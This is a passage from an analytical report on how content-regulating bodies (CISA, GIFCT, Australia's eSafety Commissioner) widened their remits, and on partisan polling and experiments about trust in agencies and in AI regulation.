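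None of the plaintiffs could show that they had standing to sue. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the platforms had their own reasons to remove content and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid-19 posts before officials started messaging them. The officials' contacts with the platforms had also largely subsided by 2022. One plaintiff, who ran a news website, attributed Twitter's action against him to the FBI's influence on its hacked-material policy, but his own statement showed that Twitter had acted under its rule against posting intimate pictures without consent.

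Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri* treated the ruling as a rebuke to the whole claim of government censorship, while Louisiana's attorney general quoted the three dissenters, who thought the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". Neither reading helps much in judging CISA, because the majority decided only whether the plaintiffs could sue, and Justice Alito's dissent dealt mainly with White House pressure on Facebook over vaccines.

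By then CISA had already given up most of the disputed work. According to a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), agency officials told NPR that they had no contact with any platform on Election Day in 2023, and the agency stopped correcting election rumours on its website as they spread. For a time, the FBI stopped meeting platforms about foreign influence campaigns. So the backlash also affected defence against foreign governments, the part of the job that critics said they accepted.

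The second Trump administration went further. In February 2025 CISA put staff who had worked on election security and misinformation on leave, and stopped funding a centre that election offices used to share warnings of cyberattacks. That spring the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by $491 million, complaining that it had focused more on censorship than on protecting critical systems. About a third of CISA's staff left during the year. Only a small team had ever worked on misinformation, so most of those who left had not been involved in it. But the administration was shrinking many agencies at the time, and some of these losses would have happened without the dispute over speech.

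The parties settled in March 2026 under a court-enforceable consent decree that bars CISA, the CDC and the Surgeon General from threatening platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech. The decree lasts ten years, covers only posts by the plaintiffs, including state officials acting in their official roles, and contains no admission of wrongdoing, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* explains that agencies may still give companies information that the companies are free to use as they wish. Officials had described switchboarding in almost exactly those terms. If their description was accurate, CISA could legally resume it, though that seems very unlikely.

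Some of the concern is bipartisan. In June 2026 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill against officials who pressure companies to suppress speech. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt thinks many of the accusations against the Biden administration were misleading or false, but he rather likes the bill. People who agree on a rule against coercion still disagree about what CISA did. The House Judiciary Committee had meanwhile extended the accusation of censorship to federal work on AI.

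### A shared database of terrorist images

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, because a propaganda video deleted from one platform would quickly reappear on another. Its main tool is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos.

A hashing method that Facebook released for general use in 2019, for example, shrinks a picture, converts it to shades of grey and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each weaker one, and these 256 digits are the picture's hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their digits, while those of a picture and a resized or slightly recoloured copy differ in only a few. The software therefore treats two pictures as the same when their hashes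 differ in about 31 digits or fewer.

When moderators at one company find a terrorist video, they upload its hash and a label, but not the video itself. Other GIFCT members compare the hash with what their users post. A match doesn't oblige a company to delete anything, since each applies its own policies to what it finds, as GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) explains. In practice, a company may well act on a match without much further thought, because sharing hashes is meant to make that possible.

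At first, GIFCT's database included only material from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. The companies could then say that governments, not the companies themselves, had decided who was a terrorist. But the list mostly reflects the campaign against al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State, so the database consisted largely of Islamist material, as Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters.

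In March 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting live on Facebook. The attack exposed the limits of relying on United Nations lists, because he belonged to no listed group. Users were posting copies of his video faster than the platforms could remove them. GIFCT added a category for footage that attackers make of their own violence, and the Christchurch attack soon accounted for more than 1,000 hashes, according to *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* (Wright, 2019). That September, the companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent body with its own staff.

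The Christchurch gunman's manifesto was still outside the rules, which did not cover writing by far-right attackers. The database also held images and videos, whereas manifestos usually circulate as PDFs. The man who murdered 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto in his own. GIFCT (2021) began its case for broader categories with these two manifestos and the one by Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011.

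In July 2021 the forum announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, other extremist publications and links flagged by a United Nations-backed initiative to its database. It planned to draw on the lists of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Culliford named the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters among the groups it would cover. By December 2022, GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) allowed material to be added because of who made it, because of an attack that had triggered the forum's emergency procedure, or because it was a type of document the rules covered.

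The member companies made this expansion openly, after publishing a report by outside experts. They founded the forum and may change its tasks, so this does not count as mission creep. But they began to rely on their own judgement instead of someone else's, and some of the new cases were politically awkward. Canada lists the Proud Boys, an American group, as terrorists, while the United States has no equivalent list for domestic groups. In January 2025 Trump pardoned or freed the members convicted over the attack on the Capitol.

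Even so, the widening caused far less trouble than it did at CISA. The main complaints came from civil liberties groups. In 2020 Human Rights Watch and others wrote to the forum that outsiders could not check the database's contents, and that governments might use it to suppress speech without going through a court. Their fear about errors is reasonable. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, described how Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of its own matching systems. The system deleted the cartoon wherever it appeared, and 98% of the 215 users who appealed won. A shared database can spread a mistake like that across several companies.

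Most voters have probably never heard of GIFCT, which may be the main reason it has caused little public controversy. It also has no public budget for an angry legislature to cut, and each member can say that it made the final decision itself. None of this amounts to public trust. If a prominent politician's supporters came to believe that the database held their posts, GIFCT could not point to a vote that authorized its work.

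### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia set up the world's first government office for online safety in 2015 and has since widened the office's remit almost entirely through legislation. Australia is therefore the best available test of whether votes from both main parties, centre-left Labor and the conservative, Liberal-led Coalition, protect a content regulator from the outcome seen in the United States.

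| Year | Main addition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Serious cyberbullying of children; illegal and restricted content | Parliament, both main parties |
| 2017 | Online safety of all Australians | Parliament, both main parties |
| 2018 | Penalties for sharing intimate images without consent | Parliament, both main parties |
| 2021 | Severe online abuse of adults | Parliament, both main parties |
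| 2024 | Minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | Parliament, both main parties (102–13 and 34–19) |
| 2025 | Duties on AI chatbots and other services to protect children | The commissioner, by registering industry codes |
| 2026 | General duty on companies to prevent foreseeable harm | Parliament, Labor and the Greens (97–43 and 36–23) |

The eSafety commissioner began with the power to order social media companies to take down cyberbullying aimed at a child. According to *The most important regulator you may have never heard of*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the office also took over an older scheme for harmful online content from the start. eSafety's *Online Safety Act 2021 receives Royal Assent* therefore slightly oversimplifies when it describes the cyberbullying work as a "singular purpose".

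The Coalition government extended the office's remit to adults in 2017. The communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2017), argued that staff had expertise in every area of online safety that "should be put to good use". This is Lee's efficiency argument for giving new tasks to an existing agency. Fifield also said the office's role had already expanded since its creation, so Parliament was partly approving a change that had already happened. The vote changed the office's general functions more than its powers. It could now advise adults, but it could still enforce the law only on the bullying of children and on the older content scheme. It gained wider enforcement powers in 2018 and 2021.

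Those powers led to two well-known disputes. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney, and the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, ordered X (formerly Twitter) to remove copies of the video. X blocked them in Australia, but she wanted them hidden worldwide because Australians can easily disguise their location. Elon Musk, X's owner, called her the "censorship commissar". A federal judge declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide the video worldwide, and she dropped the case in June.

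The other dispute concerned Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner against gender transition for children, who is known as "Billboard Chris". He had insulted an Australian transgender man on X, and the commissioner ordered the company to remove the post as abuse of an adult. A tribunal cancelled the order in July 2025. The 2021 Act requires that an ordinary reader would conclude that the author probably intended to cause serious harm, and the tribunal found that the post did not meet this test. Labor and the Coalition had both voted for the law, but the commissioner still made a contested judgement about speech on a divisive subject. The law did give the tribunal a precise test to apply, and neither main party campaigned to close the office afterwards.

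The age limit of 2024 also had support from both main parties. The Liberal senator Sarah Henderson's *Online Safety Amendment Social Media Minimum Age Bill 2024, second reading* speech praised the privacy protections that the Coalition had negotiated. But the process was rushed. InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban* reported that Parliament passed the bill in its last sitting hour of the year, a week after first seeing it, and that some Coalition senators joined the smaller parties in opposing it. The policy had clear democratic authorisation, but it received little of the debate that Koops thinks people want when they complain of creep.

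Disputes since then have been about whether the age limit works and whether it is lawful. In the commissioner's own survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, 42.1% had an account on a restricted platform in March and April 2026, down from 52.4% before the limit took effect. But 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Legal challenges were due for hearing in November.

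eSafety's remit expanded to AI chatbots without a new vote in Parliament. The 2021 Act lets industry associations draft codes of practice, which the commissioner can register and then enforce if they provide "appropriate community safeguards". In 2025 she registered six that covered, among many other services, chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children or encourage suicide, as eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes. Companies that defy an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament wrote the law before such chatbots were common, so the codes reinterpreted it, but through a procedure Parliament had designed for adapting to new technology. The change caused little partisan dispute. The justification was again the protection of children, and the industry had written the codes itself.

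### When the votes stopped being shared

The agreement between the parties broke down in November 2026 over the Digital Duty of Care Act. Online services, including games and AI chatbots, must now act against foreseeable harm before anyone complains, or risk fines of up to 5% of their global revenue. *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that this would lead to censorship, and that the commissioner rejected the warning. The American ambassador said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

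The Coalition made the same objection. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Henderson, who had supported the age limit two years earlier, now said the bill undermined safety and freedom of expression. Her party particularly feared that ministers and the commissioner could decide what counted as harmful. Labor instead passed the Act with the Greens, after agreeing to higher fines.

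Australia gives qualified support to the idea that bipartisan votes protect a regulator. Its regulator kept growing after Labor replaced the Coalition in government in 2022, while CISA lost staff and functions when the US presidency changed hands. When the Coalition turned against the 2026 bill, it objected to the expansion it had voted against, but still wanted a crackdown on harmful content under existing laws, including those it had helped write.

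But parties tend to vote together on subjects where they already agree. Protecting children is popular with nearly everyone, and that may have done more than the shared vote to prevent partisan conflict until 2026. The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to mandates. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and no defeated prime minister has accused its regulator of covering up a stolen election. Party leaders' votes are only a rough guide to what their voters think, and no one measured cross-party trust in the commissioner during these disputes.

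### Why content mandates are different

A food inspector can show that a batch of meat carries salmonella, whatever anyone's politics. A content regulator usually has no comparable evidence, because the harm lies in what somebody said and how other people may take it. Deciding that a post is harmful therefore already involves taking a view of the speech. Even falsehood is not always the test. CISA used "malinformation" for claims based on fact but used out of context to mislead or harm, which would describe much ordinary political argument. Under the 2026 consent decree, the government accepts that labeling speech this way does not remove its constitutional protection.

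The categories are also unusually easy to extend. When the FDA claimed authority over laboratory tests, it faced heavy costs and laboratories that could sue. GIFCT needed only a new line in its rules and a way to hash PDFs, because the software that matches beheading videos can also match pamphlets. Each new item also closely resembles one already on the list. If a killer's video is in the database, it is hard to explain why his manifesto is not, and once manifestos are included, the same question arises about the magazine that praises him.

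Inman Grant has described the material that her codes keep from children as "lawful but awful". That standard is defensible for a ten-year-old, but "awful" has no obvious limit. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, won an amendment during debate on the 2026 bill. It extended the definition of harm to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them. This gave a regulator of posts and pictures a say over something closer to a relationship. The concern behind the proposal is serious, but critics called it "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

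This may be why the hardest bargaining in Canberra was over who could add new categories of online harm. Labor's original bill would have let ministers add them. The government gave up that power after a Senate committee suggested changes, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), but this did not win over the Coalition.

Some content mandates avoid most of this trouble. Child sexual abuse material is a crime in nearly every country, and recognising it seldom requires a political judgement. Officials in Australia and the United States have policed it for decades without either main party objecting to the goal. The trouble grows as a regulator moves towards legal speech that one side's supporters are more likely to produce. Experiments on politicisation can test whether those supporters then lose trust in the regulator. Taylor's promised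 repeal of the 2026 Act would leave in place the commissioner's original powers over child abuse material.

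## Surveys of trust in safety agencies by party

American pollsters have asked for years about trust in the FDA, the CDC and the Federal Reserve, and more recently about who should regulate AI. They usually report the answers by party, which nobody did for Australia's online safety regulator. Democrats and Republicans give very different answers, and the gap often shrinks or reverses when the presidency changes hands. Trust in an agency can therefore fall steeply while its mandate stays the same.

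### Health agencies

KFF, a non-profit health research organisation, regularly asks Americans how much they trust various sources to provide reliable information about vaccines. It counts people who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount" as trusting. In September 2023, under President Biden, 86% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans trusted the FDA by this measure. By April 2025, early in Trump's second term, the shares were 67% and 52%. Over the same period, trust in the CDC fell from 88% to 70% among Democrats and rose from 40% to 51% among Republicans.

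These shifts nearly cancelled out in the total. WYDaily (2025) reported that trust in the FDA among all adults, including independents, fell from 61% to 57%. KFF (2026) lists 1,380 respondents for the 2025 poll, so a four-point change is close to what chance alone could produce.

The Republican gain did not last. When KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults in mid-January 2026, 55% of Democrats, 46% of independents and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had announced changes to the childhood vaccine schedule that, together with changes from the previous autumn, cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Among the roughly half of respondents who had heard at least something about this, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. The CDC's mandate had not changed, but many people disliked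 how it was using its existing power to recommend vaccines.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), run with the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, shows a larger fall. It compares a survey of 2,205 adults between 19 March and 1 April 2026 with a poll of 3,343 adults a year earlier. The question was about trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general, and the figures combine the answers "somewhat" and "a great deal". Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%. Overall trust fell from 77% to 50%, after staying around 75% from 2022 to 2025.

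Harvard's and KFF's polls both show that Democrats lost trust in the CDC, but they differ on when and by how much. Harvard's figure for Democrats was 22 points above KFF's in spring 2025 and 21 points below it in early 2026. Some of this difference must come from the questions, since someone may accept the CDC's advice on food poisoning but doubt what it publishes on vaccines. Harvard also counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters, whereas KFF appears to count many of them as independents. But a constant difference in method would push Harvard's figure in the same direction each year, so it can't by itself explain the reversal.

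The party gap also depends on the task. In an April 2025 KFF poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, less than half of each, were confident that government health agencies could ensure the safety of prescription drugs. The gap was wider on vaccine safety, with 52% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans confident. In *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, KFF's president, Drew Altman, notes that Republicans were as likely to trust Trump (74%) and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (73%), for vaccine information as their children's paediatricians (73%). He concludes that for many people any question can become a "party loyalty test".

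Democrats and Republicans agreed at least briefly in March 2020, when about 85% of each trusted the CDC, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026). KFF (2026) cautions that its question wording has changed over time, so that figure is only roughly comparable with later ones.

### Working out cross-party trust

KFF's figures for the FDA show that average trust can fall while cross-party trust rises. In 2023, the higher party share was 86% and the lower was 42%, which gives an average of 64% and a gap of 44 points. In 2025, the shares were 67% and 52%, which gives an average of 59.5% and a gap of 15 points. The average fell by 4.5 points, but cross-party trust improved on both measures, as the lower share rose by 10 points and the gap shrank by 29.

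| Agency | Pollster | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | KFF | September 2023 | 86% | 42% | 64% | 42% | 44 |
| FDA | KFF | April 2025 | 67% | 52% | 59.5% | 52% | 15 |
| CDC | KFF | September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 64% | 40% | 48 |
| CDC | KFF | April 2025 | 70% | 51% | 60.5% | 51% | 19 |
| CDC | KFF | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 49% | 43% | 12 |
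| CDC | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% | 77.5% | 63% | 29 |
| CDC | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | 50.5% | 34% | 33 |

The gap between the parties can also narrow while trust falls in both. Between April 2025 and January 2026, trust in the CDC fell by 15 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, an average of 11.5, and the gap narrowed from 19 points to 12.

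Another weakness of the gap is that its size doesn't show which party trusts the agency more. In Harvard's polls the gap was 29 points in 2025 and 33 in 2026, but Democrats were the more trusting party in 2025 and Republicans were in 2026. If the gap is positive when Democrats trust more, it went from +29 to −33, a swing of 62 points. Reports of the gap should therefore say which party is ahead. The lower share is probably the most useful of the three measures for an agency that has to outlast changes of government, since it shows how much support the agency could count on if its less friendly party won. The CDC's lower share in the Harvard polls almost halved.

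Party figures are also much less precise than totals. KFF's January 2026 poll included 473 Democrats and 367 Republicans, and each party's share had a margin of error of 6 points. The margin is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, for the gap between the two parties, and about 12 points for a change in that gap between two such polls. The FDA's 29-point change between 2023 and 2025 is far larger than that, but the 7-point narrowing of the CDC's gap after April 2025 could be chance.

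### The Federal Reserve

Polls on the Federal Reserve go back further and cover several changes of president. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) analyses 22,869 answers, from 2001 to 2023, to a question Gallup asks each April about how much confidence people have in the Federal Reserve's chair "to do or recommend the right thing for the economy". After adjustment for age, sex, education, income and year, supporters of the president's party were 24 points more likely than independents to have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, while supporters of the opposing party were only 4 points more likely. The next largest difference was 11 points, for people with a college degree.

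The gap in confidence between the president's party and the opposition grew from about 16 points in 2001 to 2008 to 20 points in 2009 to 2019 and 31 points in 2020 to 2023, calculated by subtracting one group's estimate from the other's. Independents had the least confidence until the pandemic, and the opposition did afterwards.

The University of Michigan's consumer survey gives similar results from a different question, which asks whether people have more or less confidence in the Federal Reserve than five years earlier. Republicans were the more trusting party in 2017 and 2019, and Democrats were in 2021. Jerome Powell chaired the Fed under the same statute in both 2019 and 2021, so its formal mandate cannot explain why the parties swapped places, although its policies did change in response to the pandemic.

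Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024), in *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, surveyed 5,205 American consumers before the 2024 election. Most who leaned Republican thought the Federal Reserve favoured Democrats, and most who leaned Democratic thought it favoured Republicans. Respondents who thought it favoured their own side trusted it more. They expected that if Trump won, Republicans' trust would rise and Democrats' would fall by enough to leave overall trust about the same, much as happened with the FDA.

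In January 2025 that exchange had not taken place. Binder and colleagues surveyed 3,145 people online, about half on 15 January, before Trump's inauguration, and half on 25 January, after it. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the Federal Reserve "in its ability to stabilize inflation".

| Average trust, 0 to 10 | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
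| 15 January 2025 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 25 January 2025 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Republicans trusted the bank less than Democrats did even though a Republican had just won the presidency. That had not been the case under George W. Bush or in Trump's first term. Binder and colleagues suggest that the inflation that began in 2021 may have done lasting damage to Republicans' trust in the bank, or that Republicans have become more suspicious of experts in general. The survey question may also have affected the result, because it invited people to judge a period of high prices under Biden. Five days is a short time for a new president to affect opinion of a central bank, so the old pattern may have returned later.

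### What a survey would need to isolate scope

The Federal Reserve narrowed its work between the two waves of the January 2025 survey. On 17 January, it left the international climate network that its critics considered outside its mandate. Average trust then rose in all three groups, but the inauguration fell in the same ten days, and few respondents are likely to have heard of the network. A change in either direction would therefore not show whether narrowing the bank's work affects trust.

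In all of these polls, people trust agencies more when their own party holds power, so a fall in trust after a change of government is weak evidence about the effect of scope. New governments also tend to change an agency's leaders, policies and priorities together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a real change in scope. The FDA had much the same legal responsibilities for vaccines in 2023 and 2025, yet Democrats' trust in it fell by 19 points.

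To isolate the effect of scope, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after an agency's scope changed, with the same party holding the presidency throughout. Ideally, the pollster would also have a second case under a president of the other party. If a widening under Biden pleased Democrats and annoyed Republicans, Republicans might have objected only because they were in opposition.

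Comparing the CDC with another agency would also help measure the effect of scope on trust. Harvard asked about state and local health departments as well as the CDC. In the year to spring 2026, trust in state departments fell by 14 points, from 80% to 66%, while trust in the CDC fell by 27. If the 14-point drop reflects a general loss of trust in public health, the CDC's additional 13-point drop has causes specific to the CDC. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the CDC's new leadership from that of its new vaccine advice. Measuring the effect of scope would require two agencies under the same leaders, only one of which had taken on new work. The pollster would also have to publish the comparison for each party.

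Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples, with a range of uncertainty from 6.9 to 16.6. Among people interviewed both times, the rise was 12.5 points and the range was about a quarter narrower, from 9.0 to 16.1. The party groups would still need to be large. Cutting KFF's 6-point margin for each party to 3 points would take about four times as many people.

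The wording would also have to change. KFF asks whether an agency's information is reliable, Harvard whether people trust its recommendations, and Gallup whether one official will do the right thing. None of these questions measures perceived legitimacy, since someone can think the CDC is accurate about vaccines but should not regulate rent. A suitable survey would name the new task and ask whether respondents had heard of it, whether the agency should be doing it, and whether they trust the agency overall. Harvard came closest when it asked about the agencies' past year, and 66% agreed that the agencies had focused too much on the wrong priorities. But people could agree because they thought the agencies were doing too much, too little or the wrong things.

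### Demand for AI regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. In June and July 2026, Annenberg asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said too little. This wording invites people to judge the current government, which should make Republicans less critical under Trump. The Republican share still rose from 53% in the spring, although a change of that size in a group of about 500 people may be noise.

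Two polls from October 2026 gave similar results. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter AI regulation, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but its figure for Republicans matches the Reuters/Ipsos figure. Across the three polls, support in the less supportive party ranged from 58% to 61%, and the gap between the parties ranged from 13 to 22 points.

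The parties differ more over how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll for the *Economist*. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, but majorities in every party saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems.

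In late September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, including most supporters of each party. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Republicans were more likely to give high importance to competing with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a September poll for Politico in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over other countries. Support for more regulation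 may therefore shrink, especially among Republicans, when a question mentions a drawback.

### Trust in whoever would regulate AI

In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2026). By February 2026, Democrats were the more skeptical party (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The overall share with little or no confidence was fairly stable, rising from 62% to the 67% reported by The Next Web (2026). Congress had passed no law to regulate advanced AI in either year, so respondents were judging a regulator that did not yet exist.

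Pew Research Center (2025) asked 3,605 adults a similar question in March 2025, this time about trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Mahoning Matters reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had "a lot" or "some" trust, a gap of 18 points and an average of 45% across the two parties. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 52% of Republicans did not trust to regulate AI. Party loyalty can therefore also shape trust in bodies that neither American party controls.

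In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters told Fox News (2026) that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority (57%) were confident. That was probably not the case under Biden, but the published figures do not include a comparison.

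About four in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's own supporters preferred their side. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September 2026 New York Times and Siena poll. Independent regulators seem to be more attractive. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency like the FDA, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation, while 17% trusted none of those listed. Navigator's article does not break these answers down by party. "Independent experts" is also an appealingly vague option, whereas a real panel would have particular members, a budget and someone who appointed them.

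### Regulating what AI may say

Support for regulation is weaker when the subject is political speech. Morning Consult surveyed 2,005 registered voters in May 2025 for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47% thought protecting free speech in politics mattered more than stopping deceptive content, even if some of that content got through. It reports that 37% put stopping deceptive content first, even at the expense of speech that the constitution would otherwise protect. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* adds that Republicans and independents favoured speech more strongly than Democrats did, but does not give the percentages.

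Other answers in the same survey suggest the opposite. According to FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025), 77% of voters thought free speech should be the government's main priority in laws on AI, and 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech. Many people must have agreed with both. FIRE's articles also report the share who put free speech first as 39% and 63%, apparently because they count different strengths of agreement. Only the forced choice between speech and deception is much evidence of what voters would give up, and neither side had a majority.

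In a January 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans commissioned by FIRE (2026), 72% were at least somewhat concerned that laws restricting AI-generated content could suppress criticism of elected officials. FIRE published no party figures for that question, and a more neutral pollster might also have asked about the harm such content does.

Support for policing false information also shifts with the party that holds the presidency. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, the share of Democrats who supported federal action against false information online fell from 70% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, while the Republican share rose from 28% at one point in Biden's presidency to 43% in 2025. That 43% was well below the 58% to 61% who favoured more AI regulation in 2026. Republicans were the less supportive party on both subjects, but the questions differ too much for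 the gap to show how much support would fall if speech policy were added.

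## Experiments on institutions that step outside their role

Unlike most polls, experiments can separate the effect of an agency's scope from the effects of its leaders and the party in power. Most of these experiments concern institutions that took a political side, which usually reduced trust in them, at least among people on the other side. A smaller group concerns the European Central Bank (ECB) and its work on climate change, and these experiments show little evidence of lost trust.

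### Perceived politicisation across forty institutions

*Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2023) describes six studies with 5,925 American adults. In the first, 621 people, recruited to balance left and right, each judged 20 institutions from a list of 40. They rated each one from 1 to 6 for politicisation and for trustworthiness, and estimated how many of its members were liberal or conservative.

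Congress had the highest average score for politicisation, 5.52, and scored only 2.00 for trust. Firefighters scored 1.98 for politicisation and 4.89 for trust. The World Health Organization was in between, at 3.69 and 3.74. Across all 40 institutions, the correlation between average politicisation and average trust was −0.76, so the more politicised institutions tended to be less trusted. The perceived balance of liberals and conservatives did not correlate significantly with trust.

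The −0.76 correlation is between averages for whole institutions, which usually correlate more strongly than individual answers because averaging smooths out individual quirks. Among people judging the same institution, the correlation averaged −0.28. People also trusted an institution more if they thought its members shared their political leanings. But for 35 of the 40 institutions, even people who saw the institution as on their side tended to trust it less the more politicised they thought it was.

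A correlation between distrusting an institution and seeing it as political can't show which came first. Someone may lose trust in the Supreme Court because they dislike its rulings, and only then call it political. Clark and colleagues therefore tried to change how political some real organisations appeared. They told 1,211 people about the political make-up of bodies such as the World Health Organization and a national police association. One version added that the organisation thought its members' shared leanings helped its work, and another that it had a new policy to keep those leanings out of its work.

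Neither version did much to change people's views of how political the organisations were. A second attempt used longer texts about professors and police officers, and excluded 148 people who had misread them, but it largely failed too. Clark and colleagues suspect that people already had firm opinions about these groups. If so, a promise of neutrality would change few minds about an agency with a partisan reputation.

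### The park rangers who endorsed a candidate

For the next study, Clark and colleagues invented an organisation so that participants would have no prior opinion of it. Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America gave talks in schools and published advice on hiking and camping. The researchers chose park rangers because people in the first study had rated them as trustworthy, politically balanced and not very politicised. All 603 participants read this description. Some also read that the group had endorsed Donald Trump in the 2020 election, and others that it had endorsed Joe Biden. In both endorsement versions, the group handed out pamphlets and put a campaign donation button on its website.

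Either endorsement sharply reduced trust in Get Outdoors and people's willingness to follow its advice. The endorsements accounted for 29% to 34% of the variation in the answers, a very large effect for a text that takes a minute to read. Trust in park rangers in general also fell, but by less, and the fall after the Biden endorsement was small enough to be chance. People reacted more strongly when the group backed the candidate they opposed, but no group of voters trusted it more for backing their own candidate.

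Participants then voted on whether a $100 donation should go to Get Outdoors or to one of two invented groups, one of firefighters and one of dentists. The table shows the percentage who chose Get Outdoors and the two measures of cross-party trust calculated from those votes.

| Version read | Trump supporters | Biden supporters | Neither | Lower of the two parties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
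| No endorsement | 72.5% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 63.5% | 9 points |
| Endorsed Trump | 54.1% | 12.6% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 41.5 points |
| Endorsed Biden | 33.3% | 52.3% | 37.1% | 33.3% | 19 points |

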